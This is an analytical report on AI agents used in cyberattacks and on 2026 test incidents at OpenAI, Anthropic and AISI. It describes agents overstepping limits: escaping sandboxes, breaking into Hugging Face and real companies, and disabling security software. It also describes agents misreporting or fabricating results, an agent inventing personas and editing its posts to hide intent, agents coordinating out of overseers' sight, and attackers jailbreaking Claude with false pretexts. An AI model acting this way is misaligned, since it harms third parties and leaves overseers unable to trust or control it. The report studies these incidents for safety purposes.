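The key may survive in the agent's own log. The scaffold normally returns printed output to the model, and many scaffolds also keep a transcript. If the printed key was returned this way, anyone with the transcript could look it up, and the agent could have saved it in a later step. Clark's conclusion is based on the code, which doesn't show what happened to the output on the agent's side. Sysdig may also have captured the key, since it recorded the output of some of the agent's other commands.

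The key might also be in the victim's database logs, because the agent's program put it in the text of the query it sent to MySQL. MySQL does not log the full text of every query by default, but a victim whose administrator had turned on this logging might find the key there. Nobody has reported finding it in either place.

The key would have restored only the 1,342 configuration records, not the deleted databases. The databases were probably the greater loss, although most commentary on the case is about the key.

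### Carelessness, a test, sabotage or an agent's error

Walton blames an amateur operator who "unleashed the LLM to encrypt a system" without making sure the keys were stored. This is compatible with an error by the agent. The agent wrote encryption that lost the key, and the operator neither told it to keep the key nor checked that it had. The two explanations differ mainly in whether the operator or the agent is to blame. If the operator hoped to sell the data back, the loss was unintended under either explanation.

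A test run would explain the example address, since that is what someone would type while trying out a tool. It would also fit Clark's remark to CyberScoop that Sysdig had seen no attacks on other victims. But testing an untried agent on a stranger's live databases is still an attack, and an operator who did so with no plan to return any data would have accepted its destruction. The damage would then probably not count as unintended.

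The case might also have been staged, either by the operator for attention or by someone with a product to sell. The only reason to suspect this is that the story benefits Sysdig commercially. That is a good reason to want independent confirmation, but it isn't evidence that anyone made the case up. Clark published enough technical traces for other companies to search their own records for the same attacker.

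Deliberate destruction deserves more weight, because the agent deleted the databases with no sign of having copied them and started with the valuable ones. A ransom note can disguise sabotage, as it did with NotPetya. But a saboteur with full control of the database could have deleted the 1,342 records straight away, whereas this agent encrypted them, kept the encrypted copy, wrote a note and then corrected the number in it. Sysdig's researchers regard the operator as financially motivated and found no overlap with any state or established gang. However, the victim is unnamed, so outsiders can't check whether anyone had a reason to harm it.

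An error by the agent accounts for more of the details than any other explanation. The key, the backup and the address can all look right in the code and fail only when somebody tries to use them, and a model writing quickly could easily get them wrong. The agent did test the login after creating the administrator account, and it could see from the failure what to correct. A missing key causes no failure during encryption, so the problem appears only when somebody tries to decrypt.

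All of this remains inference, because Sysdig never saw the operator's instructions, and Clark acknowledges not having seen the agent's system prompt or configuration. The captured commands would look much the same under two quite different sets of instructions. If the operator told the agent to get a ransom by whatever means it thought best, the agent chose to delete the databases. If the operator told it to encrypt the settings, delete the largest databases and leave a note, the agent did as it was told, and the only open question is whether the operator had thought about the key.

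### ENCFORGE

On 20 July, Clark (2026) reported in *JADEPUFFER evolves* that the operator had returned to the same Langflow server with a new tool called ENCFORGE. This is a compiled ransomware program, so the agent no longer had to write its own encryption. ENCFORGE looks for about 180 types of file, including most of the common formats for trained AI models, their training data and the indexes that AI applications search.

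Clark identifies the operator by the email address in the ransom note, which is the same as in June. Sysdig had published that address, so anyone could have copied it, but a copycat would have been sending victims to somebody else. The attack also came from the same IP address. In the June case, Clark had wondered whether the model had invented the email address, like the Bitcoin one. The email address reappeared inside a compiled program, which suggests that the operator had supplied it and therefore wanted to hear from victims.

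The July attack seems to have failed. The agent tried to download ENCFORGE to the Langflow server and found that the file had not arrived, possibly because the operator's server stored it under a slightly different name. It then wrote six scripts in five minutes and 24 seconds to break out of the container, the isolated environment where Langflow ran, and launch ENCFORGE on the machine outside. Infosecurity Magazine's *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models* describes the last script as running the encryption. But that script was written to copy ENCFORGE from the place where the agent had found it missing, and Clark reports no encrypted files. Sysdig's researchers got their copy from the operator's server. If the Langflow machine was a honeypot, it held no valuable models.

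Unlike the June program, ENCFORGE keeps its keys recoverable. It follows Young and Yung's hybrid scheme, with the public key built into the program, so whoever holds the matching private key can unlock the files. The program refers to a companion tool for generating the key pairs. If interrupted, it can resume without encrypting the same files twice, which could ruin them. By default it runs in a trial mode that only lists the files it would encrypt, and the operator has to add an explicit option to encrypt them. The agent's last script ran the trial mode and then the encryption, without waiting for anyone to look at the list.

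Clark nevertheless describes ENCFORGE as "ransomware built to destroy AI models", and the press repeated this. The description fits the effect on a victim who doesn't pay, but ENCFORGE is designed like ordinary ransomware. Its ransom note promises a key within 48 hours of contact and threatens to delete the key after seven days. On Windows it would delete the system's own backup copies of files, as VECT does. It can't steal data, so the operator can't threaten to publish anything and can only sell recovery. Clark estimates that rebuilding one trained model for business use costs between $75,000 and $500,000. That expense might lead a saboteur to choose such files, but it would also attract an extortionist because it makes a working key worth buying.

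Nobody has reported a successful decryption, and a program meant to be reversible can still destroy files, as VECT did. The design also doesn't prove that the operator has kept the private key. But an operator with no interest in giving files back would have had little reason to build all this.

### What the change says about June

The key was lost in the first campaign, but within three weeks the same operator had a program that doesn't rely on anyone remembering to save it. The new ransom note also omits the Bitcoin address and tells victims to email for payment instructions. By the tests of intent set out earlier, fixing the key problem is good evidence that the operator did not want it. The fix counts against deliberate destruction because a saboteur would have had no reason to make it.

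ENCFORGE would be stronger evidence if it were clearly built to fix the earlier mistake, but it may have been in development before June. It also does a different job, encrypting files on a machine. In June the agent had only a database login and seems to have found no way to reach the underlying machine. It might have improvised its own encryption because a program like ENCFORGE would have been useless to it. Clark interprets the change as a sign that the operator was investing in reusable tools, and doesn't describe it as a correction of the earlier mistake.

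Sysdig's report may have prompted the change. On 1 July, Sysdig reported publicly that paying JADEPUFFER would not bring the data back, and the operator presumably saw this. Even an operator who had never cared about returning data would then have needed a more credible product to persuade the next victim to pay. The new design therefore shows that by July the operator wanted recovery to be possible, and makes it likely, though not certain, that the operator already wanted this in June.

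On balance, the lost key looks like an agent's mistake that a careless operator failed to prevent. The deleted databases are harder to explain this way. ENCFORGE works on files and would not fix a mistaken deletion, so the July campaign is not evidence of whether the operator regretted losing the databases.

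## What agents have done beyond the instructions of lawful operators

Clark had to infer what JADEPUFFER's operator wanted, because criminals don't publish their instructions or write incident reports. Companies and government testers sometimes do, and in July and August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that agents under test had acted against real organisations that nobody had asked them to target. These operators had the agents' instructions, commands and written reasoning, so they could compare what happened with what they had wanted.

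### Error and overreach

An agent that exceeds its instructions may have made an error by misjudging the facts or what an action would do, such as deleting a folder that it takes to be a spare copy. Or it may have overreached by pursuing its goal past a limit that the operator set or that it should have inferred. One way to tell these apart is that better information should stop an agent that has made an error. An overreaching agent already has the information and carries on, so the operator has to change its training, permissions or supervision instead. JADEPUFFER's lost key looks like an error.

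A deletion of company data in July 2025 involved both overreach and error. Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an application with an agent from the coding company Replit. By Lemkin's account, the agent deleted the live database, including records of more than 1,200 executives, after being told to make no further changes. It then wrongly told him that nobody could restore the data, but Replit's rollback feature brought it back. An agent's own account is poor evidence of whether damage is irreversible, and recoverable data might have stayed lost if Lemkin had believed the agent.

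Overreach is easiest to identify when the operator has stated the limit explicitly. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), an analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, mentions an OpenAI model that was explicitly told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The model was running in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep it away from other systems. It spent about an hour finding a way out so that it could submit work to a public project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

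### Real systems taken for an exercise

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which its Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations. Claude's task was to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to the prompt, Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the security company that ran the test environment.

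The most serious harm occurred because Irregular had given the fictional target a name that happened to match a real company's web address. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the fictional company, found the real one and broke in. It took credentials and gained access to a database holding several hundred rows of live data.

In another test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, expecting the fictional company to install it. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. In a third test, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

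All three incidents began with an error caused partly by the false statement in the prompt. They diverged once evidence of the truth appeared. The research model concluded that its target was real and stopped. Opus 4.7 also recognised in all four runs that it had reached a real company, but it continued, which turned the error into overreach. In two of those runs, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise.

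Mythos 5's behavior is harder to classify. Early in the run it wrote that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then concluded that the internet was fake, partly because the computers' clocks gave the year as 2026, and never revised that conclusion. This was technically an error, but it also let the model continue its task, and more information might not have corrected it.

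In July, Anthropic called these incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. A month later, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which also covers AISI's tests, added two alignment failures: motivated reasoning, as when a model explains away evidence that it is on the real internet, and recklessness in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic now asks outside testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as descriptions of the environment. If a description turns out to be false, the agent no longer has a stated limit to obey.

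### Agents that knew the limit

The agents that attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, knew that it was off limits. OpenAI was running them on ExploitGym, a test of whether an agent can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Each agent had instructions to use one specified flaw against one target, with a warning that any other approach would fail. In early July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of these agents with its usual safeguards switched off, intending to keep them isolated from the internet and from one another.

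Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed among themselves.

The agents could discuss them because they had found a way to leave one another messages. The fullest account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation. They counted about 1,200 agents on an improvised message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. Most came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and about 5 per cent came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

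About 700 of these agents then attacked Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face's live service, gained administrator-level access to parts of its infrastructure, and downloaded four private code repositories.

METR found that most of the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, though OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions to their tasks. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. But they had read the paper that introduced the test, and believed the scorer would also check their transcripts and reject answers obtained the wrong way. OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so the agents could have submitted the answers and passed.

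The attack was therefore based on a mistake about the scorer, but it still went beyond what the user had authorized. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but continued because the task was impossible and other agents were taking part. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined in.

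A few agents held back, and one declined to take part. Another found a key that would have let it restart or delete Hugging Face's machines and decided not to, though it kept using its stolen access for other things. A third wanted to email a real researcher to ask for data, but it put the idea to the board and dropped it when another agent objected. METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did. These findings are less certain because the investigators had more text than they could read and delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models they were investigating.

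Training may have taught the models to overreach. OpenAI found that during one training run, agents increasingly probed and exploited their surroundings when the tools they needed were missing or broken, and were rewarded when this worked. Anthropic tested a similar idea by training a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside companies. The same model before this training misbehaved less, as did several of Anthropic's public models. The experiment shows that rewarding cheating can produce this behaviour, but not how much it contributed to what happened in July.

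AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 attempts by agents at a hard cybersecurity challenge. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, but nobody had explicitly told them not to use it against outsiders. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to press the project's maintainer for approval, and when someone challenged it, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code.

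In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it could solve the challenge only by going out of bounds. This doesn't fully explain the misbehavior, because agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed. AISI is still unsure when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. The edited posts might suggest that it knew, but it could have covered its tracks for the same reason if it thought the people were characters in an exercise. If it did think so, its behavior was partly an error, like those at Anthropic.

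All these agents were already carrying out an attack of some kind, so a stranger's server may have seemed a small step from the assigned target. Irregular's *Emergent Cyber Behavior* reports experiments with ordinary office work, in a simulated company where nobody real could come to harm:

- A team of agents had to find information in the company's internal wiki. When one agent met a refusal, the agent directing it would not accept that as an answer, and the first agent forced its way into the restricted document.
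- An agent had to download a file to a backup server. The server's security software blocked the file, so the agent turned the software off. The file was malware.
- Two agents had to write social media posts. They hid a password in one of them so that the company's filter against leaks would miss it.

The prompts did not mention hacking, but they urged the agents to get past errors and finish the job. The backup agent overreached, but it also made an error about the file. In the social media case, a malicious user had asked for the password to be included, so the case is less ordinary than it sounds. Irregular says only that such behaviour occurred in "a meaningful fraction of runs".

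### The harm, and how long it took to notice

None of the three organisations that disclosed incidents reported that its agents had destroyed an outsider's data. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, thought the reaction was out of proportion. He wrote in *Control. Ownership. Perspective* that the testers had removed the normal safety features to measure what the models could do, and that these were "highly artificial testing environments" unlikely to occur elsewhere yet. He called the real-world harm "negligible; arguably it is zero", reasoning that breaking into a network is not in itself damage.

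He seems right about destruction, but less so about secrecy. OpenAI's technical report, published later in August, describes agents copying some of Hugging Face's private data into public repositories to share it among themselves. They were trying to use the data for their tasks, not publish it, but for a time strangers could have found it. OpenAI does not say whether anyone did. If someone did, the loss of secrecy would be irreversible.

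OpenAI suffered some damage too. On 4 July, before the attack on Hugging Face, the agents put so much traffic through an internal service that it stopped working. METR also describes an experiment in which the agents hoped that a target program, if it crashed, might restart as an easier version they had prepared. One agent agreed to try this on its own target and never reported back. Others soon posted that the loss was permanent and that nobody should repeat the experiment. Probably no more was lost than one agent's chance at its task, but the agents learned that the step was irreversible only after one of them had taken it.

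All three operators were slow to notice what their agents were doing, even though they had logs and security staff. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to odd activity. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. After the outage on 4 July, OpenAI took the compromised service offline, then resumed the tests on 7 July. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July, and OpenAI took another week to find evidence that the intruders might be its own agents. By then, other agents had broken into more of OpenAI's research infrastructure.

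Anthropic's earliest incident happened in April, about three months before anyone found it, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed either. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of a security alert, but the misbehaviour had begun on 25 July, three days before the alert. Nobody at AISI was watching the agents as they worked. IST points out that all three cases had this in common, along with disabled safeguards and some route to the internet.

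### How often it happens

AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Two of the actions came from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the other nine runs must have been Mythos 5's. Unsanctioned actions therefore occurred in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs (about 21 per cent) and 1 of Sol's 35 (about 3 per cent). However, the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub for others to reuse, and later agents did so, which means a single decision may have led to unsanctioned actions in several of the nine Mythos 5 runs.

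Anthropic's six runs in 141,006 come to about one in 23,500, thousands of times lower than AISI's figure for Mythos 5. The two figures are hardly comparable, because AISI gave every agent internet access, while Anthropic counted runs in which Claude could have obtained it and does not say how many had an open connection. There is no exact total for the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI withheld the number of agents it launched. If it launched tens of thousands, the 1,200 on the message board were probably a few per cent of them.

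The choice of model also seems to matter. AISI tested seven models, and the five other than Mythos 5 and Sol took no unsanctioned actions in the remaining 44 runs. Those five may not have been better behaved, because a model that gives up early has less chance to exceed its instructions. OpenAI found that its agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they were allowed to work. Newer models may also be improving, since only the most recent of the three models in Anthropic's incidents stopped once it recognised that its target was real. Anthropic cautions that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison and says that it would need more testing to be confident.

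Operators can also reduce overreach without changing the model. In preliminary experiments after the July attack, OpenAI gave a model the instructions and tooling from its commercial coding product and repeated the kind of test in which the attack had begun. The model's tendency to attack systems outside the task could fall to less than 1 per cent of its earlier level. This supports Martin's point that the tests were unlike ordinary use. It also means that a rate measured under one set of instructions is a poor guide to what happens under another, so these findings may not apply to criminals and states.

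There are wider counts of incidents, but they can't be turned into rates without the number of runs. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies and wants the companies to log them systematically. TBS Graduates' *AI systems increasingly ignore human instructions*, relaying a Guardian story, reports nearly 700 real-world cases of agents acting against their users' orders between October 2025 and March 2026, with a fivefold rise in reports over that period. People were also using agents more, and had more reason to report bad behaviour once it was in the news, so the rise doesn't show that any given agent was more likely to disobey.

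None of these figures directly measures how agents behave when misused. To measure that, a tester would have to give agents a harmful goal with a limit, such as encrypting a dummy company's files so that the operator can later decrypt them, and count how often the agents broke the limit. The cybersecurity tests came close to giving agents a harmful goal, since the agents were attacking systems with their safeguards off. But the testers scored whether the attacks succeeded and didn't check whether the agents could have undone them.

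## Whether criminals and states have a control problem of their own

Nobody outside a criminal gang or an intelligence service knows how often its agents disobey. The claim that such operators have a control problem, meaning trouble getting an agent to do what they want, noticing when it does something else and stopping it, therefore depends on indirect evidence. The argument has four premises:

1. AI agents sometimes depart from their operators' orders.
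2. Misuse doesn't remove this tendency and may make it worse.
3. People who misuse agents are worse placed than lawful operators to notice a departure and step in.
4. They would mind some of the damage that results.

The argument needs all four. An operator who doesn't mind the damage has no control problem, however wildly the agent behaves.

### Departures from orders in real attacks

Tests by AI companies and AISI have shown that agents sometimes depart from orders. There is much less evidence about agents used by attackers, but in one of the clearest cases the agent harmed its own operator. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated a Chinese-speaking hacker who ran a DeepSeek model in Hermes, an open-source agent program, and sent it orders over Telegram. In response to one order, the agent started a file server in the hacker's home directory.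 Outsiders could then read everything in it, including access keys for AI services, attack programs, lists of targets and logs of the agent's earlier work.

Unit 42 considers the exposure unintentional, because the hacker had elsewhere emptied directories after use and turned off conversation logging. The agent seems to have made the mistake by choosing a bad directory in which to carry out a reasonable order, but Unit 42 does not quote the order, so the hacker may have named the directory. Closing the server would not let the hacker take back what the researchers had already copied.

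We can't tell from this case and JADEPUFFER's lost key how common such errors are. An attacker might reasonably accept them as a normal business risk, like a faulty program or an unreliable partner. That seems right for someone attacking a single company, but the risk adds up over many attacks. If, for illustration, an agent had a 1 per cent chance per victim of destroying something its operator wanted intact, the chance of at least one such loss would be 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26 per cent, across 30 victims and about 87 per cent across 200. These figures assume the attacks are independent. If the losses come from one bad instruction that the operator reuses, they may hit many victims at once.

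### Deceived, stolen and untested agents

The best-known misuse of an agent by a state is a spying campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, against roughly 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins and estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the hands-on work.

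Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work, so the operators falsely claimed to work for legitimate security companies and told Claude it was helping to test defences. Their software also split the attack into small, harmless-looking technical tasks and gave them to separate copies of Claude that had no access to the wider plan. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs has confirmed a July 2026 campaign against Taiwanese government networks in which the attackers may have used a similar pretext. In SecurityBuzz's *AI Agents Autonomously Breached Taiwan Government Networks in Four Days*, Matt Hartman of the technology group Merlin mentions reports that the operators presented the attack as authorised testing.

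These lies hide both the crime and the operator's real purpose from the agent. An agent that believes it is testing a client's defences has no reason to guess that the operator wants to sell encrypted data back and so needs the key. An agent that sees only one step can't tell that the step will ruin a later one. In Anthropic's own tests, a false statement about the environment contributed to Claude's attacks on real companies. But the pretext could also make an agent more careful, because security testers are supposed to leave the client's systems working. Finding out which effect is larger would require comparing deceived and informed agents on the same task, and no such experiment seems to have been published.

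Operators who rely on stolen access also risk losing it in the middle of an attack. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a politically motivated hacker who ran a campaign for a month entirely on other people's access keys for AI services. The rightful owner of such a key can cancel it at any time, and the developer can ban the account. If either happens during an attack, the agent loses its model and can't finish the job or repair what it has broken.

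Buyers on the black market may not know which model they are using. Anthropic found a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that sold discounted access to Claude but secretly passed its customers' requests to a different model. An attacker who tested an agent through such a seller could end up using a different model in the attack.

Attackers also have to choose a model that will do what they ask, which may not be the most reliable one. The hacker whom Unit 42 investigated had set up several models, and Unit 42 thinks safeguards on Western services probably led the hacker to favour DeepSeek. In the session that Unit 42 recovered, the agent abandoned one line of attack and researched others by itself, but did not break into anything. The hacker's manual attacks took data from three organisations. The agent's failure is only weak evidence against the model, because the targets' settings blocked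 the attack and would have stopped a more obedient agent too.

A careful attacker could test an agent before using it on a victim, and some attackers do run tests. Anthropic describes a Chinese-speaking espionage group that tried its attack programs on laboratory copies of the security products it meant to defeat. The hacker with the stolen keys also built a small test setup. Both were testing whether a break-in would work. They learn little from this about what the agent will do once inside, because a copy of a firewall doesn't contain the victim's payroll or its only set of backups. Another group, which Anthropic calls GTG-50020, ran an automated attack pipeline directly against working systems without human supervision.

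The evidence therefore supports the claim that AI agents still tend to destroy more than their operators intended when they are misused. Misuse could plausibly make this tendency worse, but nobody has measured whether it does.

### Noticing that something has gone wrong

The Chinese group's operators could not trust what Claude told them. Anthropic reports that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". Claude reported credentials that did not work and presented public information as critical discoveries, so the operators had to check every result. *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*, Irregular's commentary on Anthropic's report, adds that this checking slowed the campaign and remains one of the practical barriers to attacks without any human involvement.

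An operator who needs a result straight away can easily catch a false claim of success, for example by trying a password to see if it works. But an operator who reads that the decryption key is safe, or that a copy of the data exists, may not test the claim until a victim has paid. The comment about a backup in JADEPUFFER's code was such a claim. In the espionage campaign, Claude also kept the running record of services found, credentials taken and progress made, which allowed the operators to resume after interruptions and hand work to one another. Anyone who used that record to check Claude's work was relying on Claude's own account.

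Many operators also know little about the networks they attack. Anthropic's 2026 investigation covers suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and threatens to publish it. These suspected affiliates typically gave the agent a general goal and left it to study the victim's systems, write the programs and report back. Anthropic notes that "very often" the operator may not understand the environment. An operator who doesn't know what a database is for can't judge how much harm deleting it would do.

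Attackers are also poorly placed to repair a mistake. A company whose agent causes unintended damage can call the victim, compare logs and offer help. An attacker whom the victim has shut out would have to break in again or persuade the victim to cooperate, and the victim would be unwise to trust an attacker's offer of help.

This premise is weakest in its comparison with lawful operators, since Anthropic, OpenAI and AISI were also slow to notice what their agents were doing. A criminal who watches one intrusion closely might notice a problem sooner than a laboratory running tens of thousands of agents. Misusers therefore seem badly placed to control their agents, but not always worse placed than lawful operators.

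### People and fixed software at the decisive steps

Attackers can avoid much of the problem by having a person approve the agent's most important steps. The Chinese group's operators approved the move from scanning a network to attacking it, the use of stolen credentials to go further, and the final choice of data to take. In one example Anthropic describes, Claude worked for one to four hours, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

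Anthropic's second example shows a limit of such approvals. Over two to six hours, Claude logged in to a database, mapped it, created a hidden account for later use, downloaded the results and sorted them by value. A person reviewed the results only afterwards, spending five to twenty minutes on this and on approving what to take. That person could decide what the group kept, but could no longer prevent a mistake inside the database, such as a wrong deletion. Anthropic does not report any destruction in the campaign, and late approval may be good enough for a spy who only copies files.

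In the attack on British schools, the division of labour seems to have been closer. The attacker was an affiliate of the 3AM gang, meaning a partner who uses its ransomware in attacks. Baciu inferred the division from the timing of commands on 13 September 2026. The attacker ran a command, repeated it unchanged 41 seconds later, changed one part of it 49 seconds after that, and rewrote it for a different tool after a further 47 seconds. Each of nine retries came 40 to 101 seconds after the previous attempt, however large the change. A person writing by hand would have needed longer for the rewrite than for the small correction. Earlier commands that day were simpler and came two to sixteen minutes apart, about the pace of someone reading the output and deciding what to do next.

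Baciu presents this as an interpretation. Bitdefender had no access to the attacker's machine and can't rule out that a person was copying text between the model and the school's network, which would have given that person even more control.

The affiliate also seems to have left the encryption to ordinary software. Nearly everything else in the attack used tools already on the schools' computers and a few public ones, but the encryption program was separate malware. If that program worked properly, a model could not have lost the key by improvising. JADEPUFFER's operator also moved toward separate encryption software with ENCFORGE.

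Both precautions reduce the problem, and a ransomware gang that uses them has probably dealt with the most expensive error, but they don't cover everything else an agent touches. In the school attack, one of the commands that looked machine-written was for the schools' backup software and used a port and login method that did not match the manufacturer's documentation. Baciu considers this mismatch typical of writing from memory. A wrong guess at a login does no damage, but a wrong guess in a command that deletes or overwrites backups could destroy data that the gang's key could not restore.

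Approvals also take time an agent is supposed to save, and some operators remove them. The hacker in Unit 42's investigation had configured four AI coding tools to act without asking permission. *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* (Hunt.io and Diachenko, 2026) describes a similar choice by another operator, but the ministry has not acknowledged the incident, according to The Record's *Hackers used autonomous AI agent to spy on Thailand's finance ministry*. The researchers relied on files they found on an exposed server and saw no sign that anyone had taken data, so the argument here does not rely on their account.

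Even in the confirmed attack on Taiwan, it is unclear how much of the work people did. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026) takes its description from Dream, an Israeli security company, which reported a system of several agents working with minimal human steering. According to SecurityBuzz, the ministry confirmed a "hybrid AI-assisted" campaign. The government's confirmation establishes that the attack happened, but not whether anyone was supervising the agents.

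### Whether attackers would mind

Ransomware gangs have said several times that an attack went further than they wanted. The best-known case is the May 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, which shut down the main fuel pipeline network on the US East Coast. The FBI blamed a group called DarkSide. According to Insurance Journal's *Colonial Pipeline Ransomware Attackers Say They Seek Cash, Not Chaos* (2021), the group announced that its goal was "to make money, and not creating problems for society". Krebs on Security (2021) also quotes the group's promise to check the companies its partners wanted to attack. The group needed this check because its partners chose some of the victims.

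DarkSide gave up very little by making this promise. Conti, another gang, gave up more after it attacked Ireland's public health service, the HSE, in 2021. It had demanded $20 million, but released a decryption key for free once leaked patient data had drawn press attention. It still threatened to sell or publish the data it had stolen.

The reviewers thought it highly likely that the HSE would have suffered "significant data loss" without the key, according to extracts from its independent review (2021) in an article by SC Media, a security news outlet. They could not say how much data it would have lost, because it copied its backups to offline tape only periodically. Even with a working key, recovery took nearly five months.

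In December 2022 a partner of the LockBit gang attacked Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children (SickKids). Twelve days later, LockBit apologised and offered a free decryption program, according to ITPro's *LockBit issues rare apology for Toronto SickKids ransomware attack*. LockBit said the partner had broken its rules and that it had expelled them. By 1 January, SickKids had restored more than 60 per cent of its priority systems and was still assessing whether to use the program. The hospital had already reported delays to diagnosis and treatment before LockBit made the offer.

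The argument requires only that the gangs wanted less harm than they caused, whether or not they felt remorse. They may have feared the police, bad publicity or the loss of future customers, and DarkSide and LockBit could use their statements to blame partners. Conti and LockBit each gave away a decryption key they might have sold, which is better evidence than an apology that they wanted less harm. The three cases can't show how common this attitude is, since they became famous partly because such statements are rare.

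LockBit's trouble also shows that gangs had a control problem before they had AI agents. According to Dark Reading's *Holiday Spirit?*, the gang took 20 per cent of the proceeds and its partners kept the rest. It could therefore threaten a disobedient partner with the loss of future income, which wouldn't work on an AI agent. But an operator can quickly rewrite an agent's instructions, and an agent won't leave for a rival gang.

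The bigger difference is that an agent's mistake may be impossible to reverse. LockBit's partner had used the gang's own software, so the gang could offer the means of decryption after an attack that it says it had forbidden. If an agent writes its own encryption and loses the key, its operator cannot decrypt the data. In that case, an operator in DarkSide's position, with a national fuel supply at stake, would have no quick way to end the crisis.

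Some attackers would not mind an agent that destroys more than they intended. A saboteur wants destruction, and many extortionists may not care what happens to a victim who doesn't pay. The hacker who used stolen keys attacked European political organisations and planted malicious code in at least one victim's backups, so that restoring them would reinfect the system. An attacker like this has much less to lose if an agent breaks things.

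Spies usually want to go unnoticed, and an agent that crashes a server or deletes a mailbox gives them away. An intelligence service may therefore care about a small accident that a criminal gang would ignore.

### Criminals compared with states

States have better means of controlling agents than most criminals, but they don't always use them. A government can pay for full copies of a target network and spend months rehearsing. But testing no longer reliably separates states from criminals, because even a group that includes undergraduates can now run a laboratory. Money also doesn't guarantee containment. The makers of Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iranian nuclear equipment, built a self-destruct date into it, and it still spread to computers in several other countries. An agent's behaviour is harder to examine in advance than that of a fixed program like Stuxnet.

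Legal review should also favour states. In *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues (2026) at the US Army Cyber Institute describe a "control deficit" in military use of agents, meaning that agents' abilities are growing faster than the means to use them responsibly. The law of armed conflict relies on human judgement, and they ask who exercises it when no person is watching. They are partly optimistic, citing research suggesting that agents can act in the spirit of the law without constant supervision and might avoid some errors that people make under stress.

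They also expect armed forces to delay using an agent whose decisions they can't explain or predict. A ransomware gang has no lawyers to slow it down. They say America's rivals also "face no comparable constraint", but they assert this without studying how those rivals approve operations. NotPetya, which Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence, suggests that the law limits some states weakly, if at all. States also hire contractors, who may have wide freedom and little oversight. Members of APT41, a hacking group that works for the Chinese state, have attacked video game companies with ransomware for their own profit.

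Operators who can wait can supervise their agents more easily. Espionage campaigns can last for months or years, so a pause of twenty minutes while a person reads the agent's findings barely delays them. Extortionists need to finish before the victim notices them. Anthropic found that one breach by suspected ShinyHunters affiliates took only hours from first access to mass theft, and that another went from a single stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. A state at war might have the same reason to hurry.

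The largest difference may be scale. One of those affiliates took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, belonging to over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours. Agents did nearly all of the work, too fast for anyone to follow closely. States generally choose their targets with more care, but those targets are also more dangerous, such as military networks. Criminals therefore probably have control problems more often, but a state is more likely to have the worst single failure.

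### Forecasts of losing control altogether

Operators can still switch off the agents discussed so far. In March 2026, a group of researchers considered what might happen if they couldn't. They described highly autonomous cyber-capable agents (HACCAs), which could plan and run attacks for weeks or months without supervision, as capably as at least ten experienced hackers with up to $1 million to spend. No such system existed when they wrote, and most of what follows is forecast.

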